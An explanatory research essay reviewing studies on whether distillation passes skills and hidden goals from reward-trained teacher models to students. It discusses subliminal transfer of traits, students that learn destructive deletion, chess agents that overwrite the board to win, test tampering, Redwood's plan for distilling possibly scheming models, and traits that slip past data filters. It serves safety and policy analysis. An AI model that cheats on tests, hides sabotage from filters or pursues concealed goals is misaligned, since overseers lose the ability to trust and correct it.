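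In code, this is reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, starts from an existing reinforcement-learning program. The student generates attempts as usual, the teacher's weights supply the probabilities, and the program uses the score above in place of the reward. The company notes that this change takes a single line in some programs. The company sets the discount to zero, so each token gets credit only for its own score.

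A discount of zero means a horizon of one step, which here is a single token, so the example rule would allow this training. But suppose the teacher is Model B, which usually searches the code first because doing so led to passing tests 200 steps later. The student gets credit for searching immediately, because B's training has already converted the distant reward into next-token probabilities that favor searching.

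The arrangement looks much like the remedy for reward hacking that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, in which an overseer rewards each step without seeing the outcome. That remedy depends on the overseer's judgement not being a product of long-horizon rewards, a condition that isn't met if B is the overseer.

The short horizon is also partly an implementation choice. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that the full gradient of the divergence has a second term, which common implementations drop. This term gives an early token credit for how closely the student agrees with the teacher later on. In a two-step toy problem, the student's reward was 2/5 with the term and 1/3 without it. Thinking Machines tried discount factors above zero and saw no improvement. Still, a developer who kept the second term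 would be training over a horizon as long as the whole response, without any outcome reward.

### Accuracy and cost

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both methods started from the same version of the model, which had already been trained to imitate text from larger Qwen3 models.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU-hours |
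|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teachers' text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher on both tests with a tenth of the compute. But as with DeepSeek's R1 students, that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Qwen's training process for its large models includes two stages of reinforcement learning, and during one of them the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

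A bigger teacher may simply know more, so Thinking Machines also ran a version with two models of the same size. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The student reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, and the company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation overall. It explains that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a strategy that works, and a student that copies the final strategy can skip the search.

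In another run, the student trained on one problem, a limit involving cube roots, for 20 steps of 256 attempts each. It then roughly matched the teacher's score on AIME 2024. This is a single experiment on mathematics, but it suggests that the size and variety of a training set may be a poor guide to how much skill the student gained from it.

Standard on-policy distillation, like training on L_prob, needs the teacher's probabilities, which a customer who can only buy finished text usually cannot get. Agrawal and colleagues offer a variant that needs only samples of what the teacher would write next, so this restriction is probably not permanent.

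### When students exploit the teacher's score

Thinking Machines called the teacher's score "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because the teacher's probabilities measure whether a token is a plausible continuation of the text so far, which the student wrote.

In August 2026, Yu, Yu and colleagues reported in *Mismatch Matters* that student models had learned to agree with their teacher by repeating themselves. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of attempts that got stuck in a repetitive loop rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after it. One attempt repeated the words "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Repetition increases agreement because any language model that has read the same sentence sixteen times will predict it again. Sixteen repetitions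 cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the researchers gave the teacher text ending in one of the student's loops, it continued the loop 93% of the time.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found an even more lopsided case. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The figures for the teacher's own answers were 2.1% and zero. The training curves looked healthy throughout. Before training began, the teacher already scored the student's overlong, repetitive answers higher than the student's other attempts, although it rarely wrote such answers itself. Evidently, a model that does a task well can still be a poor grader of another model's attempts.

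Both groups also found remedies. Cui and colleagues gained about three points of accuracy by ignoring attempts that hit the length limit. Training the student with ordinary imitation first also helped, and Qwen's recipe already includes this step. Yu and colleagues capped the penalty for tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, and directly trained the student on tokens that the teacher rates as likely but the student rarely produces. For a badly matched pair of models, this raised accuracy from 6.9% to about 20% and cut the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

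A loop of filler text is a nuisance rather than a danger. Since each token is scored separately, the student is not rewarded for steering into a loop, but it is penalized only slightly once it is there. This is milder than the rigged tests in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. Still, on-policy distillation leaves more room for unanticipated solutions than imitation of a fixed text, because a student that copies saved trajectories cannot change what it will be graded on.

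A student can get worse as it moves towards a better teacher. Agrawal and colleagues describe a case with three possible answers: excellent, mediocre and bad. The student mostly gives the mediocre answer. The teacher is better on average because it often gives the excellent one, but it almost never gives the mediocre one. The first updates take probability away from the mediocre answer, and enough of it can go to the bad answer to make the student worse.

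Successful distillation may make a student more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues distilled two reward-trained models into the model both had started from, and accuracy on AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1% with the better teacher. But given up to 1,024 tries per problem, the original student could solve every problem that the distilled students solved. The students were small and no larger than their teachers, so the result may not hold for a student with a much stronger teacher. It also gives regulators only limited reassurance, because a model that usually succeeds is a very different product from one that succeeds once in a thousand tries.

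### One model as both teacher and student

A developer can also use one model as both teacher and student, as π-Distill does. In self-distillation, the teacher's prompt contains extra information that the student doesn't see, such as a worked solution, error messages from a failed attempt or test results.

If the extra information in the teacher's prompt describes how an attempt ended, that outcome affects the training. The loss is still a divergence between two sets of probabilities and contains no reward, so an inspector who read only the formula would miss the outcome's influence.

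Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found that accuracy under this method peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Their student models began to refer to a "reference solution" they had never seen, because they were imitating a model that had been given one. The paper's fix is to encourage or discourage each attempt according to whether its answer is correct, and to use the teacher only to set how strongly each token is adjusted. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) does something similar with a separate teacher. Its 4-billion-parameter student averaged 56.0% on ten mathematics tests after on-policy distillation, 57.4% after reinforcement learning and 59.0% after the mixture. Gains like these give developers a reason to mix the two methods whether or not any rule distinguishes them.

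### Training specialists and merging them

Several developers now build their main models by training separate specialists with reinforcement learning, one for mathematics, another for coding and so on, and then using on-policy distillation to combine them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained the previous model with a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but for V4 replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists, each trained with supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning.

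*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists three other model families that combine specialists in related ways, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a similar stage for the larger of its two models. This approach is appealing because teams can work on each specialist separately, and DeepSeek reports that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes from averaging the specialists' weights or training on all the tasks at once.

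Two of these recipes differ by a single term. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes its merging stage as reinforcement learning and gives each token the score

log p(v | h) − log q(v | h) + α × (outcome score)

where α sets how much the outcome counts. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model built from twelve specialists, leaves the outcome term out. The explanation is that each specialist learned from outcome rewards, so "its reward is already implicit in its distribution" and adding it again would be largely redundant. On tasks of more than 100 steps, the example rule would forbid the merging stage with the extra term and allow the one without it, though the developers of Solar expected the two to teach much the same thing.

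The specialists would still break the rule if their tasks were long enough, but this matters only if the rule covers models that the company never releases. The model the public uses can have a final training stage with no outcome rewards, even though all its teachers depended on them.

Merging works very well on the tasks the specialists trained for and less well beyond them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found that merged and distilled students averaged 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of mathematics problems. On harder contests, the students scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from. The students inherited part of this decline from the reward-trained specialists, which had got even worse at those contests. But using a teacher that was better at the contests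 didn't fix the problem.

A cleaner test used a tiny model and artificial problems. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations also improved the teacher on problems of 15 to 17. Distillation passed most of the teacher's improvement on to the student, 93% to 96% of it in the range both had trained on and 76% to 86% on the longer problems.

Skills learned through rewards may even be easier to merge than skills learned through supervised tuning. In an experiment with five specialists, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) recovered the skill of a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning but struggled with two specialists trained by supervised tuning. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviors the shared starting model already had, so the student is likely to produce them and get credit. However, one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter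 model is weak evidence.

### What a definition of imitation has to specify

A rule that exempts models "trained only by imitation" has to define imitation. The definition is more useful if it depends on who produced the text, who selected or scored it, and by what criterion, rather than on the loss function, which is a poor guide.

| Training | Who wrote the text | Who selected or scored it | Criterion |
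|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from books | People | Authors, editors and readers | Many, often including whether it works |
| Copying all of B's attempts | B | Nobody | None |
| Copying B's successes | B | The developer | How the task ended |
| Filtering and refitting in a loop | The model itself | The developer, or users | How the task ended |
| On-policy distillation from B | The student | B | B's probability for each token |
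| Self-distillation with test results | The student | The same model, shown the results | Its probabilities, given how the task ended |

Guha and colleagues found that removing the filter for correct answers reduced their student models' performance only slightly. A definition based only on selection by outcome would therefore let a developer copy all of B's attempts and keep most of the benefit. If the definition instead depended only on whether a reward-trained model wrote the text, a developer could avoid it by starting with a model that had never received a reward and running the filtering loop on that model's own attempts.

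Counting all selection by outcome as reinforcement learning would be too broad, because almost any collection of human writing has been selected this way. Textbooks print proofs that work, and programmers keep code that runs. Such writing is still limited to what people thought of doing, which was Cohen's reason for exempting imitations of humans. Repeated selection and retraining removes that limit, because each round selects from behaviour that the previous round made more common.

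A definition closer to the purpose of the example rule might therefore exempt training on text that people wrote, however they chose it. It would exempt training on a model's text only if the outcomes of long tasks had not shaped the model that wrote the text, any model that scored it, or the choice of what to keep. A developer that generates its own training data could check this in its records, but one that collects text from the web often could not tell which passages a model wrote, let alone why someone chose to post them.

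## Whether the student inherits goals as well as skills

Model C imitates Model B, which learned from outcome rewards on 300-step tasks. If those rewards gave B a long-term goal of its own, such as protecting its source of reward from interference, a regulator would want to know whether C also has that goal or has only learned how B fixes bugs.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the student inherits the teacher's goals as well as its skills. Theorists have argued for both answers, and experimenters have studied simpler traits, such as a fondness for cats or a habit of deleting files.

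### Predicting an agent and being one

A system is goal-directed if it picks actions for their expected effect on some outcome. If one way of reaching that outcome is blocked, such a system looks for another.

The argument for inheritance is that predicting a model with a goal can require working out what would achieve that goal. Suppose that B always tries to make the tests pass, and that C has been trained on thousands of projects in which B does so. To predict B's next command in a project unlike any of these, C has to work out which command would help to pass the tests, because that is how B would choose. A network that does this computation and then issues the command is, for practical purposes, pursuing B's goal. If C can't do the computation, it will fail on unfamiliar projects, which makes it safer but also a poor copy of B.

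The opposing argument is that a predictor is not trying to bring about any particular outcome and is often unsure what its teacher would do. If B's trajectories show it acquiring extra computing power in a particular way, C will acquire computing power in the same way. If a new resource becomes available, a goal-directed agent will probably take it, since resources help with almost any goal. An ideal imitator will take it only if it is confident that B would have. But the ideal imitator can recognise its uncertainty and check before acting. Networks trained with the −log p loss extrapolate instead, and it is hard to predict whether one would take the resource, ignore it or destroy it.

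With more computing power, a goal-directed agent gets better at reaching its goal, while an imitator gets better at predicting the teacher it was trained on. This is reassuring if the teacher is a person, but less so for C, whose teacher, B, may already be more capable than the regulator wants. If B's developer later finds and corrects a bad goal in B, C keeps whatever it learned from the old version.

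A commenter replying to a post by the pseudonymous essayist gwern takes a position in between. The commenter argues that a model trained on saved text is less goal-directed than one trained by repeatedly reinforcing its own samples, but still somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate goal-directed agents to predict them well. Most of its training goes into covering everything that might come next. Repeated reinforcement trades some of that variety for quality, and so makes the model more goal-directed.

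### Why a good predictor can be a hesitant agent

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) makes part of this argument precise with a card game. A player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best strategy is to choose diamonds every time.

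A model can also be trained on players who choose at random, then asked to play as the winners did. Of the random players, 1/8 play three diamonds and win, while 1/4 open with hearts and win. Only a third of the winners therefore opened with diamonds, so the model opens with diamonds a third of the time. It predicts the winners perfectly but plays too cautiously. Opening with diamonds is usually a mistake for a random player, who will probably spoil it with a heart later, but not for the model, which always continues with diamonds because every winner who opened that way did. In effect, the model chooses its opening as if its later moves would be worse than they will be. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

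The cure is to retrain the model on its own winning games, which is the filtering loop from the previous section. In this game the odds of opening with diamonds double each time:

| | Opens with diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 38% |
| Model that imitates the winners | 33% | 67% |
| After retraining on its own wins once | 50% | 75% |
| Twice | 67% | 83% |
| Three times | 80% | 90% |

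Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal strategy in any game with finitely many states, actions and steps and a win-or-lose reward, as long as the starting model gives every action some chance. The incoherence also shrinks to zero in the limit. They tested the method on noughts and crosses, using a tiny model trained on all 255,168 possible games. When asked to win while moving first against a random opponent, the model scored 0.71 on average, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of retraining, it scored 0.83. But its measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6, so it had not yet become more coherent by that measure.

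A related problem appears when the teacher knows something the student can't see. For example, an expert trader buys a stock because he has private information that it will rise. A student without that information guesses, buys, and then treats its own purchase as evidence that the stock will rise. A student that copies B's actions without B's reasoning could make the same mistake. In a game where the model had to open a padlock with a partly secret code, retraining on the model's own attempts cut this false confidence about eightfold, but the share of locks it opened hardly changed.

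Incoherence comes from imitating a mixture of good and bad players. C should be much less incoherent because it imitates a single, very competent agent that usually follows good first moves with good later ones. E should be more incoherent because it learned from text by all sorts of authors. If so, pure imitation of a strong agent removes one of the main reasons to expect imitators to be weak agents, and a few rounds of filtering would remove much of the rest.

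### Copying a model that may be scheming

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines whether developers could use distillation to get rid of bad goals. The developers start with a powerful model that may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well so that it can work against them later. They train a weaker, trusted model to imitate it. In the central case, they distil what the powerful model learned from rewards back into the base model it started from.

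The main hope is that developers can choose what the student copies. The original model may have learned to scheme because its training needed tasks on which it kept reward hacking. Once that powerful model exists, developers can collect its work on other tasks, remove any hacks they find and train the student on the rest. Their filter can be less reliable than one used during reinforcement learning, because no model is being rewarded for hacks that get past it.

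A more speculative hope is that the student will only predict what a schemer would do, rather than become one. It might then be unable to influence how it generalises when developers retrain it, as a real schemer might. The student might also spread its predictions over several possible schemers, some with bad strategies that developers could catch. Further training to imitate people, or a weaker model that doesn't scheme, might stop it from predicting schemers altogether.

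Redwood also describes three ways this could fail. The powerful model might hide sabotage in its work too subtly for the filter to catch. Training might rebuild the teacher's internal structure in the student even from harmless examples, because the exact pattern of the teacher's choices reveals so much about it. Capable models might also tend to become schemers whatever the examples contain.

The plan's last step is a little reinforcement learning, which the student needs to regain its skills after learning to imitate a weaker model. This step carries its own risk, because the quickest way for the student to perform well may be to go back to imitating the schemer. The example rule would allow this step if the tasks were 90 steps long. Redwood suggests labelling each distillation example as the work of either a possibly misaligned AI or an aligned one, then doing the reinforcement learning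 only under the aligned label. It is unknown whether the good behaviour would survive.

Redwood rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising overall. Its analysis includes no experiments, but others have tested one of the risks it describes, that harmless examples can pass a teacher's traits to a student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, using a system prompt (an instruction that applies to a whole conversation). They then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything else. The student was the same model without the system prompt. After supervised fine-tuning on the numbers, the student often named the cat as its favourite animal.

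Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + d, where d is a small change that made the teacher like cats. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs on number prompts. The two models' outputs on those prompts then differ by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

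s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the numbers reflect any difference between them. Since the same weights also affect what the model says about animals, the student can pick up the teacher's liking for cats too. If the student starts from different weights, d describes a change to a different network and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues indeed found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

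A system prompt has an effect similar to changing the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits than liking cats. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. After training on those answers, a student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, did not improve.

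They also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task no student could have seen before. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0, the teacher scored 0.92 and its student 0.38. The ability transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's words alone learned only the format of the answers.

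### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The number of additional weights depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

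The trait also depended heavily on the system prompt, so it doesn't look much like a goal. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model.

The claim about LoRA now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each kind of pair, they counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and measured how much the animal's probability rose for those students.

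| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison | Median rise among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The medians for the less similar pairs overstate the effect, because they exclude the students that showed no clear effect, which were the large majority.

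Results from larger models are similar but less consistent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that loved cats. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while Qwen students named them in 57% to 80%. The same paper notes that ordinary prose carries traits between model families more easily than numbers do, which matters because real distillation mostly uses prose and code.

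Training data may still contain information about a trait that the student fails to pick up. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would best explain a set of numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they found named the right animal, and the search also worked on data that had barely changed the student. Some of these students did acquire the trait after a small change in method, such as adding 16 random tokens to their system prompt. A failed transfer in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that another developer's student has not inherited the trait.

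Hu and colleagues also studied whether a model can pass on a trait just by selecting training data. A small OLMo model, prompted to be sycophantic, picked 25,000 pairs of answers from an existing collection of 740,000, none of which it had written. Training on its choices made other models more sycophantic, including models from unrelated families. This is a reason to ask who selected or scored the training text, as well as who wrote it.

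On-policy distillation also transmits preferences, such as a teacher's preference for a particular animal. Tang and colleagues found that it did so more consistently than training on saved numbers, and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. The students' text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher gave its name an unusually high probability. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, though some remained between copies of the same model.

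Redwood's central case and Thinking Machines' same-size experiment both distil a reward-trained model into a copy of its own base model. This setup preserves skills from reinforcement learning with relatively little compute, but it is also the one in which hidden traits pass most easily to the student.

Testing a teacher's preferences may not show how much of them its student will inherit. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using specially written documents. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but their students picked up much less of it. Predicting what a student will inherit would therefore require knowing how the teacher was trained.

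### Agents that delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested the transfer of actions rather than favourite animals. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account. This teacher then generated 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files or producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, such as "delete" and "prune", and trained students with the same starting weights as the teacher on the remaining plans.

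The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could either delete something or take a reversible action. The researchers first recorded which action the agent chose in a single reply. They then built a simulated environment in which the agent could look around without penalty and its actions had effects. Of the two control students, one had a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other had a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action.

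| Model | Destructive choice in a single reply (%) | Destructive first action in the environment (%) | Episodes in which something was destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

Students of all three teachers learned to write short plans that commit immediately to an action, which is sometimes destructive, so some of the effect in single replies was unrelated to deletion. When the agents could investigate first, the controls fell back almost to the original model's level, but the students of the deleting teacher did not.

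The results varied a lot between training runs. Three identically trained students chose destructive actions 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. In transfer from Llama to Qwen, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students ended up well below the original Qwen model. The effect also appeared in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A second language model checked 1,200 of the remaining plans for any hint of destruction and removed one, but this extra filtering did not make the students safer. Dang and colleagues could not work out what transmits the habit. One possibility is that the students learned something from which tasks were missing, because the first filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. If so, an auditor could correctly approve every example and still miss the problem. However, the larger models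 kept most of their data and still showed the effect, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

### When the examples show the bad behaviour

The examples in these experiments looked innocent, but a student of B may also be trained on examples of B misbehaving. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on examples of gaming a test, and the models then misbehaved more widely. According to Nief and colleagues, an earlier paper by Betley and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuning on a narrow task, in this case writing insecure code, can make a model misaligned in general.

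This matters for agents trained on software tasks, because the usual filter, which keeps only attempts that pass the tests, can make the problem worse. If B sometimes passes by tampering with the tests, the filter will keep those attempts and discard honest ones that failed. C would then learn from demonstrations of cheating without ever being rewarded for cheating. *School of Reward Hacks* suggests that C might also misbehave in ways other than cheating on tests.

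Wider misbehaviour is still different from a long-term goal, since a model can give harmful advice and cheat on many kinds of task without any plan that connects these acts. But if a narrow set of supervised examples can change a model's general character, imitation probably transfers more than skills.

### Abilities the teacher no longer shows

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide the best evidence that copying a model's outputs can fail to transfer some of what the model has learned. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design only on English. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random initial weights, to match the English-only model's outputs. Both did so almost perfectly, so nobody could have told them apart by their behaviour.

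The difference appeared when the researchers tried to teach all three models Korean. The bilingual model relearned it quickly, since its weights still held much of its earlier Korean ability. The fresh student learned about as slowly as the model that had never seen any Korean. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

A developer who wants to remove an ability usually has no clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore also took a model with both abilities, suppressed one of them with existing unlearning methods, and distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for arithmetic, with a method that had suppressed multiplication and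 division poorly. That teacher still got 6.8% of those problems right, compared with 1.3% for the best method, so its student could presumably still learn some of the skill from it.

A commenter on a forum post about *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* objected that the method is much like filtering the training data, with the suppressed model serving as the filter. That makes the result less surprising, but doesn't make it wrong. A randomly initialized network can learn only what is in its training signal, so it won't learn Korean from a signal that contains none.

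*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by one of the researchers, extends the idea to deception. If a model hides bad aims behind good behaviour, a fresh student would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be". The essay calls its explanation of why this might work speculative, and it assumes that hidden traits don't pass between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues have since shown that they sometimes do, though weakly. The approach also requires the teacher to keep up the pretence in every example. If B occasionally acts on its hidden aim and the filter misses it, C may learn to imitate that behaviour.

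Even if the essay is right, someone worried about B's abilities has little reason to be reassured. Starting from fresh weights may keep the student from inheriting what B conceals, but the student still learns B's skill at long tasks, because the developer chose the examples to show that skill.

### Habits and long-term goals

The experiments show that a student can inherit preferences and habits, sometimes from data that gives no sign of them. They also give some reasons to doubt that those habits are goals.

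Dang and colleagues tried 20 tasks in which the instructions forbade deletion, for example because an account was evidence in a lawsuit. The student models deleted things 0% to 3% of the time in all but one case, where the rate was 14.1%. The students had learned to delete by default, but clear instructions override that default. By contrast, a system with a goal of deleting things would look for ways around the instructions or wait until nobody was checking.

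A model that waits for the right moment to misbehave needs a conditional rule, and the evidence on whether students inherit such rules is mixed. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour, possibly because the teacher had learned it weakly. Dubiński and colleagues had more success with a harmless rule, training students on number sequences from a teacher that answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. The students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others. Students trained on the numbers alone, without the teacher's probabilities, needed about 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best. Recognising when it is safe to misbehave is much harder than spotting a name, but these students learned a condition that appeared nowhere in their training data.

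Standard tests of subliminal learning also can't establish exactly what the student acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that when a teacher loves owls and its student starts to mention them, the student may have picked up the love of owls or merely the idea of owls. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how a teacher's preference affected 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's liking for green more than for emerald. If goals passed on as imprecisely, C might end up with a goal related to B's but not identical, and a test designed around B's exact goal could miss it.

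A chess experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closest to the case of B and C. In it, an agent plays against an engine that it can beat only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the board position. The researchers searched for a steering vector that would make a Qwen model do this, and scored each candidate by how often the model won and how seriously it hacked. This score is an outcome reward, although they used it to find a single vector rather than to train the model's weights. The steered model, which served as the teacher, tried to hack in every game and won 90.6% of them.

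The students began as the same Qwen model and trained on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 sequences of numbers. In chess games of up to 100 steps, they tried to hack in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The original model tried to hack in 10.9%, and students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3%. The students therefore acquired a tendency that came from rewarding outcomes, although this training included no chessboards or rewards.

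The trait was a tendency to cheat in one kind of game, which the researchers had deliberately rewarded in the teacher. Nobody checked whether the students would plan further ahead, protect their ability to cheat or cheat elsewhere. The other teachers in these experiments got their traits from a prompt or from supervised fine-tuning, so their results are even weaker evidence about goals that arise from long-horizon rewards.

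A direct test would start with a teacher that had developed a goal through outcome rewards on long tasks and pursued it across different tasks and against instructions. Researchers would filter out every visible sign of the goal, then distil the teacher into two students, one that shares its base model and one that doesn't. They would then put both students in situations where the teacher's habits and its goal would lead to different actions. Producing such a teacher is probably the hardest step. Dubiński and colleagues used chess, letter counting and French as stand-ins because reward-seeking and secret loyalties are difficult to produce and measure reliably.

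## What later supervised tuning hides and what it removes

Model C has to learn everything from B's examples, but D starts with B's weights. Its developer fine-tunes them on new examples, perhaps to make the model more polite or to stop it tampering with tests. If B's bad habits no longer appear, the tuning may have erased whatever produced them, or it may have masked them by changing the model's visible behaviour without removing what it had learned. A masked habit or skill can return after a little more training, or sometimes just with a different kind of prompt.

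### Why a small update can be enough

Fine-tuning changes a model only as far as its examples require. Suppose that B, partway through a bug-fixing task, either tampers with the tests or fixes the code. Let g be the score that the network gives to tampering minus the score it gives to the honest fix. The probability of tampering is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

With g = 2, B tampers 88% of the time. The developer now trains the model on examples of honest fixes, with the usual penalty, −log(1 − p). Training pushes g down in proportion to the slope of this penalty, which is p. The slope starts at 0.88. When g reaches −5, the model tampers 0.7% of the time and the slope is only 0.007, about 130 times smaller. Training now barely changes the network, which may still be able to tamper. A small change close to the output can lower g by 7 without changing the circuits that work out which test to edit.

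The change can also depend on context. If all the new examples are chats, the network may learn to lower g only when its input looks like a chat. In an agent task, g would then still be 2, and D would tamper as often as B did. But real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so a change learned from chats affects other tasks too.

A student with fresh weights has no earlier circuits to keep, which is why the fresh students in the Korean experiment relearned the language so slowly.

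### An early experiment with wrappers

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied masking in models small enough to analyze in detail. They first trained a model to count how often a given letter, such as a or b, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's, using strings that often contained exactly one more b than a's. The model could get those strings right by counting the a's and adding one.

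When pretraining had included few questions about b's, models tended to take this shortcut and stopped giving correct counts of a's. But the old skill remained. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the correct counts in models tuned with a low learning rate, and a simple readout of the middle layers could often still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the thin layer of new behaviour a "wrapper".

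"Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks" concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. That now looks too general. Even in the paper's own experiments, a higher learning rate sometimes did more damage to the old skill, and later work on larger models has found that fine-tuning can hide skills and can also remove them.

### Safe in chat, unsafe in agent tasks

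The experiment closest to the case of B and D is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding.

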